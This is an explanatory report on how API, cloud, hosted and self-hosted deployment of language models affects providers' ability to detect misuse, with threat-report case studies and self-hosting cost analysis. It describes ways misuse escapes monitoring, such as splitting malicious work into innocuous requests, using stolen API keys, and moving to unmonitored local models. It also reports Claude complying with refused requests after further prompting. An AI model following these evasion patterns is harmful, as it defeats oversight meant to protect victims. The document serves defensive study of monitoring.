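# Self-hosting or API access: how cost, speed and data control affect the detection of AI misuse

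## Ways to run a language model and who can see its use

A language model is software that produces text in response to text. Organizations commonly use one through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send a request, or prompt, over the internet to a company that runs the model and receive an answer. That company can check the prompts and answers for misuse, meaning the use of a model to cause serious harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks, sexual images of children or weapons development.

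Many capable models can also run on machines that the user owns or rents, where the company that made the model cannot see how it is used. If organizations move much of their work from APIs to machines they control, who can still notice misuse depends on who runs the machine, who pays for it and who holds a copy of the model. These can be three different parties.

### Weights, tokens and inference

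A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, defines them as the parameters that determine what output a model gives for an input. A developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of text, split into tokens, which are units of text that are often parts of words. Models process and generate text in tokens, and companies charge by the token. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Every prompt has to reach a machine that holds the weights, so whoever controls that machine is best placed to read the prompt.

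Some developers keep the weights of their models private and sell only access. These models are closed, and a company that serves its own closed models is a provider. Other developers publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall released weights, and anyone can study, modify, share and run them on their own computers or cloud accounts. A download site can take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

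A user who holds the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can adapt it to a language or a trade, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

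### Six arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a provider's own API. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that the provider can enforce rules on use because it controls every point of access. OpenAI, for instance, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. The strictest option is zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store prompts or answers after processing a request. Even then, OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review. The provider knows who its customer is, but often not who is typing.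 If a travel agency builds a chatbot on the API, the provider has an account for the agency but not for the agency's customers.

Many organizations buy a provider's closed model through a cloud company, a firm that rents out computers and may resell models alongside them. Who reads the prompts then varies from one cloud to the next, even for models from the same provider. Anthropic's Claude models are a good case:

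- On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, Anthropic itself operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes an option in which the model runs on Azure machines, but Anthropic's safety systems still flag content for Anthropic to review. Microsoft handles the billing.
- On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the cloud company does the watching. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, its own staff may review what classifiers flag, and none of it goes to Anthropic.
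- On Google's cloud, as of August 2026, both companies could look. Google Cloud logged every prompt and response to the Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, and customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had to permit sharing with Anthropic.

Azure's arrangement for selling OpenAI's models is similar to Amazon's. OpenAI has no access to the prompts, but Microsoft runs automated checks for signs of abuse, lets authorized employees read flagged material, and can limit or suspend a customer's access.

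These terms change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 launched on Amazon Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which wanted to keep them for 30 days and have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that the data for every earlier model on the service had stayed inside AWS. Within about six months the sharing had stopped. AWS now reviews the content itself, and its *Data retention* lists the old setting as a legacy mode with no effect. A statement about who sees Claude traffic "on the cloud" is therefore of little use unless it names the cloud, the model and a date. Anthropic's *Covered Models* does require at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models on every platform, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers.

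Customers can also use an open-weight model through a host, a company that serves such models over an API, whether or not it made them. To the customer, this is much like using a provider's API. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* observes that a host that runs inference is in a position to monitor use. However, a host that can monitor use does not necessarily do so. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts, and Together AI, a specialist host, lets a customer's administrators turn off prompt storage. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

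The developer of a hosted model learns little about its use. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft does not share prompts with the developers of models it hosts in this way, though it may share the customer's contact details and volume of use. Some customers use an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts and providers. OpenRouter stores no prompts by default, with narrow exceptions, but it records metadata such as the number of tokens in each request and screens traffic for child sexual abuse material.

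Self-hosting begins with the fourth arrangement, an open-weight model on rented machines. The organization becomes an operator and runs the model itself, while the cloud company supplies only the computers. Microsoft's catalogue offers a version of this that puts the weights on dedicated virtual machines managed by the customer. The cloud company knows who is renting and how much, and it can end the contract, but it generally cannot see the prompts. AWS says its server system has no mechanism for any AWS employee, at any privilege level, to log in to the machines or read their memory.

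An operator can also run the model on its own servers, with no outside company between its staff and the model. This is difficult with large models because they need so much hardware. Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, needs at least eight machines with eight graphics processors each, or 64 processors in all, according to a summary by NeuronFeed. Few people have the hardware to run such a model, although anyone can download it. NTIA said in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where someone at least knows who the tenant is.

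Smaller models run on a laptop or a phone. Partnership on AI warned that many open models work on fairly cheap hardware, where misuse may go unmonitored. The download is the only common point of contact with an outside company. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the local-inference program llama.cpp, found that running models locally can reduce dependence on the big cloud providers while increasing dependence on Hugging Face, the site where many users get their models. Such a site can remove a model from its listings but can't see what anyone does with a copy after downloading it.

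The six arrangements divide the powers that matter for detecting and stopping misuse as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the customer's identity | Who can cut off access | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider; customers only through fine-tuning that it offers |
| Provider's model through a cloud company | The cloud company, the provider or both, depending on the model and the cloud | The cloud company; sometimes also the provider | The cloud company; also the provider where it runs the service | The provider; customers only through fine-tuning on offer |
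| Open-weight model served by a host | The host and any go-between | The host or the go-between | The host, but the customer can take the same model elsewhere | The host; also the customer, with its own copy |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The operator | The cloud company | The cloud company can end the rental, but the operator can keep the weights | The operator |
| Open-weight model on the organization's own servers | The operator | No outside company | Nobody outside the organization | The operator |
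| Open-weight model on a laptop or phone | The user, and an employer that manages the device | No outside company, apart from any record of the download | Nobody outside, once the weights are on the device | The user |

The biggest change in visibility comes when a customer moves from a host to a rented machine, because no outside company can then see the prompts. Access becomes harder to cut off one step earlier, when the customer moves from a provider to a host. A provider can take the model away by closing an account, but a customer whose host does so can have the same model running with a competitor the same day.

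*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing models at inference and finds that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use. These fifteen are ready only where the deployer, the party that runs the model, cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. On an API, the deployer and the user are normally different parties, so the deployer can police the user. An operator that self-hosts is both, so if it misuses the model, there is no cooperative deployer to rely on.

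### Open-weight, self-hosted and unobserved

A large volume of open-weight model use runs through companies that could look at it. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz reported that in mid-2026 open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that he could assign to a named open or closed model. OpenRouter counts only requests that pass through its own API, so a company serving the model to others handled every token in that 69.1%. People often treat open-weight use and self-hosting as the same thing, but this figure contains no information about self-hosting. It is also a poor sample of the market, since OpenRouter attracts developers who switch models readily, and Tunguz adds that open models are still a fraction of overall inference.

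An organization that hosts its own model can still monitor the people who use it. If an employee of an insurance company asks the company's self-hosted model to write letters impersonating a bank, no provider sees the request, but the company may well log every prompt with the sender's name. Keeping an organization's own administrators away from its data takes extra work. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with highly sensitive data on how to build a special machine image for this purpose. An employer can also monitor use alongside an outside provider or host. If an organization turns on logging at OpenRouter, its administrators can view everything its members send.

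How much a self-hosted model's logs help detect misuse depends on who operates it. An employer's logs cover only one organization, and the employer may never read them. A fraudster who runs the model himself, alone on a rented machine or a laptop, is outside those logs and goes almost unobserved, at least until his letters reach their victims.

### From visibility to lost detection

A party that can see prompts may not review them, and the traffic that moves to self-hosting may have contained no misuse. The table alone therefore doesn't show how much less misuse would be detected after a move to self-hosting.

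How much detection is lost when users leave a provider's API depends first on what the provider's monitoring catches today. If it catches little, little is lost. Users may leave because of the cost per token, latency (the wait between request and answer), blocked requests, the risk of losing access, or a wish to control their data. These reasons matter more to some users than to others, which affects how much use has already moved and how much is likely to follow. Misuse need not move at the same rate. If most misuse already takes place on open-weight models, or if criminals prefer to stay with the strongest closed ones, the amount of ordinary business traffic that moves is a poor guide to the harm. An estimate of the net loss must also subtract whatever misuse hosts, cloud companies, employers and others outside the AI industry could catch in the provider's place.

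## What monitoring by the model's provider catches

Provider monitoring means the automated and human checks a provider runs on its own traffic to find misuse. Providers publish regular reports on the operations they have shut down, but the reports contain little about operations the checks missed.

### From sign-up to ban

A provider's checks begin before a customer sends the first prompt. Anyone who opens an account gives contact details, a paying customer also leaves a payment record, and the provider can block countries it does not serve, as Anthropic does with Iran. Many of the people described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, got past these checks, but the details they left can still help investigators link accounts later. Theft also weakens the checks, because software that uses an API identifies itself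 with a key, a secret string of characters, and a thief who has the key looks to the provider like the customer it was stolen from.

Once requests arrive, classifiers check them one by one. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model itself, that scores content for signs of a particular harm. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI also uses a tool from Thorn, a child-safety organization, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Google combines classifiers with protections inside its Gemini models. The model itself can also refuse requests. When an Iranian malware developer made openly malicious requests, Claude refused nine out of ten. Refusals and real-time classifiers can stop an answer before the user receives it, while later layers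 mostly act after the model has answered.

Other tools analyze many requests together, across one customer's sessions or across accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Detection takes longer this way because a history has to build up first.

Staff then investigate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the origins of the company's leads. Investigators work out what the user was doing and how, and where the evidence allows, who the user is. If they confirm misuse, the provider bans the accounts and may warn others. After finding affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters among its users, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and victims. The provider also uses investigators' findings to build new classifiers, which can make later misuse easier to catch.

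### Misuse that no single request reveals

Suppose an intruder uses an AI model to do most of the work of stealing a company's customer database. The intruder asks in turn for a list of the company's internet-facing servers, an explanation of an error on its log-in page, a script that checks whether some passwords still work, a command that exports a table, and a summary of the table's contents. A systems administrator might ask for any of these in an ordinary week. A classifier that sees one request at a time therefore has no good reason to block any of them, and blocking such requests would also block many administrators.

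The five requests together are stronger evidence of an intruder than any one of them alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an intruder, and that each request is ten times as likely to come from an intruder's account as from an ordinary one. After the first request, the odds that the account is an intruder's are about 1 to 10,000, too low to justify a ban or even an hour of an investigator's time. Each further request multiplies the odds by ten, so after all five they are about even. This calculation overstates the evidence because it assumes that the requests are independent. An administrator who makes one of them is likely to make the others too, so the real odds would rise more slowly.

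The sum also works only if the provider still has the first four requests when the fifth arrives. Anthropic says it retains traffic to its Fable and Mythos models because some forms of misuse become detectable only across many requests. Retention is difficult for customers with strict privacy duties. If the five requests come from five accounts, the provider must first link the accounts. Anthropic linked 29 Claude accounts to one person in Bangladesh, who used them to produce fake political news in fixed batches of headlines, stories and image descriptions.

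Real cases often look as ordinary as the invented example. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find parts for customers who were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. The work consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, each ordinary on its own. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes malware named HONESTCUE that sends a fixed prompt to Gemini and receives code in return. Google judged that the prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone unaware that malware had sent it.

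Claude's safeguards stopped nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer, but they were less consistent when the developer split the same work into small pieces in later sessions. A high refusal rate on blunt requests is therefore weak evidence that safeguards will stop patient users, who are likely to be more dangerous.

Providers can detect some misuse by its volume. Google recognized in real time a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, apparently to train a copy. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September 2026 some such campaigns involved more than 100 million prompts. However, copying a model mainly harms the company that owns it, and detecting these campaigns is little evidence that a provider would catch an intruder who needs only a few dozen answers.

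### Four operations and when Anthropic noticed them

In the earliest detection among the biology cases in Anthropic's report, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The research would have altered how the virus spreads and escapes immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would be done at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request.

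Investigators found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts that month and informed governments and other AI companies. Although the signal was fast and accurate, the platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit written results of the same chikungunya research. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

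All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organization Wagner, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. This person was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station and telling the model to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Anthropic doesn't say when this began, but the station was already broadcasting the material, and Telegram channels and local news outlets were spreading it. Anthropic rated the operation four on a six-step scale of how far an influence operation has reached. Claude had refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

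The ShinyHunters affiliates did far more damage before Anthropic stopped them. They stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology company. Anthropic reports that it detected and banned the accounts, but this took far longer than the intruders needed to complete a theft. It does not name the signal that led to the bans.

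In the fourth case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, Bamako, used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the platform was finished and running on local machines with a local language model, so the ban ended Claude's part in the design work but did not affect the surveillance. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons had similarly prepared to work without Claude by building simulation tools that run offline. It had also test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

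Provider monitoring can still reveal misuse early. A social media company usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but a provider may see the planning and drafts. Weapons programmes have traditionally been discovered through recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic was able to observe several at the design stage. If the same people had used a self-hosted model, Anthropic would have lost that early view and the chance to warn anyone.

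It is harder to tell how much harm a provider prevents by seeing misuse early. Most of the influence material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, but such operations often fail even without intervention. One French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, whose 8,913 or more articles drew almost no visible response. Anthropic dates signs of coordination to September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onward, so at least eleven weeks passed before the ban, although Anthropic may have noticed the September articles only in hindsight.

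Attackers are also getting faster. Mitchell describes a case from Google's investigations in which intruders used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a mass theft of log-in details in less than six hours. Only real-time checks could have stopped it. Checks that need days of history would find such a campaign only after it had ended, though they could still help warn victims and recognize the same people next time.

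### Leads from outside

Anthropic's report describes how the company found each of nine influence operations. Outside tips led it to two of them, the radio case and a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic looked into after OpenAI reported a repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own detections or investigations. For most of those seven, it does not explain what prompted the investigation, so we can't assume that automated monitoring caught them all.

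The Kenyan tip suggests that each provider sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more and more of the actors OpenAI disrupted appeared to use several AI models. One of them, an influence operation probably of Russian origin, had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. The provider that sees the incriminating request may not be the one whose model did most of the work, and a ban by one company leaves the user's accounts elsewhere open unless the companies share information.

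Google can match activity on its AI service with evidence from attacks. Its February report describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The phishing made the purpose of the earlier searches much clearer, but by then the messages had been sent. Google disabled the assets involved.

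### Counts of banned accounts

Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Anthropic's notes on the data, automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts. The total number of bans was higher, because the analysis left out accounts on which the company lacked enough detail. About 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) had used AI to create offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

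Other published material is harder to add up. In its February report, Google says it disabled the assets associated with each government-backed group, but doesn't say how many. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a set of case studies, including two named scams and four covert influence operations. Anthropic also publishes reports on its enforcement actions under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but these cover only certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer service.

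Even a complete count of bans would be a poor measure of misuse, because an account does not represent one person or a fixed amount of harm. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, while a single account in one of the biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A ban on someone who asked for malware and never used it also counts the same as a ban on an espionage group.

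Changes in the number of bans are also hard to interpret. If bans double from one year to the next, there may be twice as many attackers, the classifiers may have improved, or the same attackers may have opened more accounts. A fall could mean that safeguards deterred people, that people left for models nobody monitors, or that the provider became worse at finding them. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about how much detection would be lost by self-hosting.

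### What the threat reports leave out

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. This is reasonable in a report meant to help other defenders, but readers can't use the mix of cases to estimate how common each type of misuse is or how well monitoring deals with ordinary fraudsters.

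The reports include some failures. In a case linked to Chinese security agencies, Claude initially refused a request but complied after further prompting. In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but they all come from operations it eventually caught, so the reports leave out any operations it never noticed.

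The same gap makes a lack of reported misuse hard to interpret. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may be the reason. A researcher planning experiments on avian influenza did all the work on models from Anthropic's weakest class, because classifiers blocked the subject on stronger ones. But misuse of the new models may also have gone unnoticed, and there was little time to find any, since Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and the report's cases end in August.

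Providers' lists of bans and case studies don't show the catch rate, the share of all misuse that the provider detects. Suppose a provider catches 900 harmful operations in a year. If there were 1,000 in total, the catch rate is 90%, and a large move to self-hosting could eliminate much useful detection. If there were 90,000, the catch rate is 1%, and the move would change little. Nobody outside the providers can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and the providers may not know either.

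### Measuring the catch rate

A provider could measure part of it with planted accounts. Testers would open accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse against harmless targets, without telling the investigators which accounts were theirs. If the provider caught 120 of 200 accounts imitating one kind of misuse, its catch rate for that kind would be about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The test would also show how long detection takes, which the case studies often omit. The measured rate would probably be too high, because testers imitate the misuse they know about, which is also what the classifiers were built to find. A separate rate for each type of misuse would be more useful than an average, since a provider may be good at recognizing child abuse images but poor at recognizing a slow intrusion.

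Attacks that victims discover can be used to check a provider's monitoring without relying on testers to imagine the attacks. Investigators would collect attacks in which the intruder used a particular provider's model, then check whether the provider had already flagged the account. If it had flagged the accounts behind 20 of 50 such attacks, its catch rate would be 40%. If the provider caught 80 attacks in total over the same period, the full number of attacks using its model would be about 200, since 80 is 40% of 200. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

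The estimate is sound only if the two ways of finding attacks are independent, and they probably aren't. A clumsy intruder is easier for both the victim and the provider to notice, so the calculated catch rate is too high. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools in that attack were fast at the expense of stealth and left noisy forensic traces. Any sample that starts with victims will overrepresent attacks like this one and underrepresent quiet espionage.

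Tracing an attack to a provider takes evidence, such as an API key inside a piece of malware or a log on a machine the intruder used. The HONESTCUE malware was traceable because its samples contained calls to Gemini. Google is unusually well placed to check its monitoring against known attacks. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May (2026) draws on both Gemini and the work of Mandiant, Google's business that helps organizations respond to break-ins. Google could count how many of the Gemini users behind Mandiant's cases its own monitoring had flagged before the victim called.

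A third option is to have people review a random sample of accounts that no system has flagged. Serious misuse is so rare that the sample must be very large. If reviewers checked 10,000 accounts and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. On a service with a million accounts, that would mean about 300 undetected offenders. Staff would also have to read the conversations of thousands of innocent customers.

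Each of these methods would give a rough answer, which would be enough. Estimating how much detection self-hosting removes requires knowing only whether providers catch most serious misuse, about half of it or very little. The published evidence can't yet show which is true.

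## What self-hosting costs per token

A customer who leaves a provider's API to save money can pay a host to run an open-weight model, in which case the host can still read the prompts, or run the model itself, where outside companies can't see them. How much detection is lost when customers seek savings therefore depends on which option is cheaper, and that depends mostly on how busy the customer could keep a machine.

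### From an hourly bill to a price per token

Providers and hosts charge one price per token for input (the prompt) and a higher one for output (the answer). An operator pays for a machine by the hour, whether or not anyone is using it. To compare the two, divide the hourly cost by the tokens that the machine actually processes in an hour:

> Cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilization)

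The hourly cost of a rented machine is its rent. For a machine the operator owns, it is the purchase price spread over the machine's working life, plus electricity and upkeep. Utilization is the share of the machine's possible output that people use. At 25% utilization, a token costs four times as much as at 100%.

*Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, a benchmark by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tested one Nvidia B200 chip running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the chip processed 44,489 tokens per second, or about 160 million per hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median advertised rent of a B200 at $7.99 an hour in November. A renter would therefore pay about 5 cents per million tokens at full utilization, 20 cents at 25%, 50 cents at 10% and $5 at 1%.

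In late November 2026, OpenRouter listed 20 hosts selling the same model. Many charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which comes to 20 cents per million for the benchmark's mix of prompts and answers. To match that price, the renter would have to run the chip at 25% load day and night, processing about 29 billion tokens a month. The cheapest hosts charged $0.03 and $0.15, or just over 4 cents per million for the same mix, which the renter could not match even at full load.

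Those hosts probably pay less for their chips than the advertised rent. SemiAnalysis calculates a cost of 1.1 cents per million tokens, using its own estimates of the hourly cost of a B200 at the largest cloud companies. Some of the cheapest hosts are also slow, delivering between 11 and 51 tokens per second to each user, which suggests that they process more requests at once on each chip.

### Batching

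A model produces an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch weights from its memory. Fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip that serves a single request spends much of its time waiting. If 50 requests are in progress, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to compute the next token for all 50. With this technique, called batching, each extra request costs almost nothing until the chip runs short of memory or computing power.

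In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's H100 chips. Patil is an engineer at the US insurer GEICO but did the study independently. These are the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a chip costing $6.98 an hour, with prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 256.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
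| 1 | $7.60 | 38 milliseconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 44 milliseconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 49 milliseconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 114 milliseconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 418 milliseconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

Increasing the load from one request per second to 25 cut the cost per token by 95% and lengthened the typical wait by less than a tenth of a second. Beyond 50 requests per second, waits grew and the cost hardly fell. Across three models, each tested at two levels of numerical precision, a token cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request per second as at full load. *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil's post for GEICO, also gives a range of $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. That wider range covers different models and numbers of chips, so it overstates the effect of load alone.

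One request per second is 86,400 requests a day. A firm of 1,000 people who each send 30 requests in an eight-hour day would produce about one per second during office hours and almost none at night. It would pay close to the highest price in the table, and even more if it kept the machine running overnight.

A host that serves many companies can keep its chips busy by adding customers, especially since customers in different time zones are busy at different hours. A company that runs a model only for itself can't do this. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research institute imec cites average utilization of 15–22% for machines that serve companies' internal developer tools, and says even well-run installations rarely exceed 25–35%.

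Pooling customers matters most for very large models, because even the minimum hardware needed to hold one is expensive. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that needs at least 64 chips, would cost about $373,000 a month to run on B200s at November's median rent, even if it received no prompts. A lone operator would have to pay that whole bill, which a host could divide among thousands of customers.

Batching also makes it easy to underestimate how many tokens a machine can produce. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. They calculated that renting one would break even at 3.7 billion tokens a month against an API price of $0.60 per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion against $0.15. They put the chip's output at only 288 million tokens a month and concluded that token prices alone could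 not justify renting even one chip.

However, 288 million tokens a month is roughly what two or three users would receive. In the same tests, the chip served 200 users at once at more than 20 tokens per second each, or over 10 billion tokens a month. An operator that kept the chip about a third busy could therefore break even against the higher API price. But few organizations have that much work for a small model, and many hosts now charge less than $0.60 for a much larger one.

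### A break-even estimate, reworked

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how long a company would take to recover the price of its own hardware. Their model has four steps:

- Monthly volume = tokens per second × 3,600 × operating hours per month
- Monthly API bill = one third of the volume × input price + two thirds of the volume × output price
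- Cost of self-hosting after *t* months = hardware price + monthly electricity × *t*
- Break-even time in months = hardware price ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

A comparison of nine open-weight models with five closed ones found that small models on a $2,000 consumer graphics card broke even in 0.3 to 3 months. Medium models on hardware costing $15,000 to $30,000 took 2.3 to 34 months, and large models on $60,000 to $240,000 of hardware took 4.3 to 69.3 months. The ranges are wide largely because the result depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Self-hosting looked cheap next to Claude 4 Opus, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, but much less attractive next to GPT-5, at $1.25 and $10.

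The break-even estimate for gpt-oss-120b depends heavily on its assumptions. Pan and colleagues assumed that the model runs on two A100 chips costing $30,000 in total and generates 220 tokens per second for 176 hours a month, or 139 million tokens a month. By their formula, that many tokens would cost $987 at GPT-5's prices. Electricity for self-hosting costs $21 a month, so a company would save $966 a month and recover the $30,000 in about 31 months.

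That result holds only if the machine works at its full assumed speed through every office hour. It also depends on the mix of tokens. The paper describes a 2:1 ratio of input to output, which suggests that two thirds of the tokens are input, but its formula applies the output price to two thirds of them. The difference is large because GPT-5's output costs eight times as much as its input. The calculation also compares an open-weight model with a more expensive closed one, although the company could buy access to the same open-weight model from a host.

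The following table changes these assumptions one at a time and keeps the $30,000 of hardware and the $21 for electricity.

| Assumption | Monthly API bill | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As published, against GPT-5 | $987 | 31 months |
| A quarter of the use | $247 | 11 years |
| Input is two thirds of the tokens | $581 | 54 months |
| Same model from a host at $0.15 and $0.60 | $63 | 60 years |
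| Same model from a host at $0.03 and $0.15 | $15 | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, at $0.10 and $0.50 | $51 | 83 years |

Self-hosting never becomes cheaper than using the cheapest host, because the machine's electricity alone costs more than the API bill. The machine also would not break even against the host that charges $0.15 and $0.60 if it were used only a quarter as much as assumed.

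The paper's assumption that two A100s produce 220 tokens per second works against self-hosting, because with batching they could probably produce far more. If they produced ten times as much with the same electricity, and the company used all of the nearly 1.4 billion tokens a month, the break-even time against the host charging $0.15 and $0.60 would fall from 60 years to about four. A company that needs only 139 million tokens a month would gain nothing from the extra capacity, so its break-even time would still be 60 years.

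Pan and colleagues leave staff costs to future work. IntuitionLabs' *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026), a cost comparison by a company that sells private inference, cites an estimate of $275,000 a year for a specialist engineer. At that rate, two hours of the engineer's time a week would cost more than the $966 monthly saving against GPT-5.

Pan and colleagues use 50 million tokens a month to separate medium-sized companies from large ones, but Olympio and colleagues cite their paper as finding a break-even point of about that volume. The break-even point depends on the hardware and the API price. At 50 million tokens a month, the gpt-oss-120b machine would take about seven and a half years to break even against GPT-5.

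### A test with 64 coding tasks

In July 2026, imec gave the same 64 programming tasks to open-weight models running on its own machines and on rented ones, to the commercial APIs for those models, and to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing by task is better than comparing by token, because a weak model can use many tokens and still fail.

The table gives the cost of running all 64 tasks. The column for November rents multiplies Sarı's median prices by imec's running times. The cost of owned hardware is spread over five years and excludes power and maintenance.

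| Model and machine | Tasks solved | API | Rented, July | Rented, November | Owned and always busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 on one H200 | 37.1% | $57.67 | $1.62 | $2.15 | $0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four H200s | 41.9% | $2.13 | $7.19 | $9.53 | $1.90 |
| GLM-5.2 on eight B200s | 63.3% | $92 | $71.23 | $108 | $13.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5% | $98 | – | – | – |

For DeepSeek's model, self-hosting makes little financial sense. A company would have to keep its four H200s 89% busy for five years to match the API's price, even before counting power and maintenance. Much of the reason is caching, which reuses the work done on text the model has already processed. A coding assistant sends the same files repeatedly, so up to 98% of its input can come from the cache, and DeepSeek charges very little for that part.

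Ownership is easier to justify for GLM-5.2, since eight B200s need to be only 15% busy to cost less than the API. At 20% utilization, the 64 tasks would cost about $69 on owned chips, against $92 over the API. But power, maintenance and staff would offset some or all of the difference. The machine also could not serve many people, since tasks took three times as long as on Claude with just eight sessions at once. Renting the chips cost 23% less than the API in July, but at November's median rent it would cost about 17% more than the July API price.

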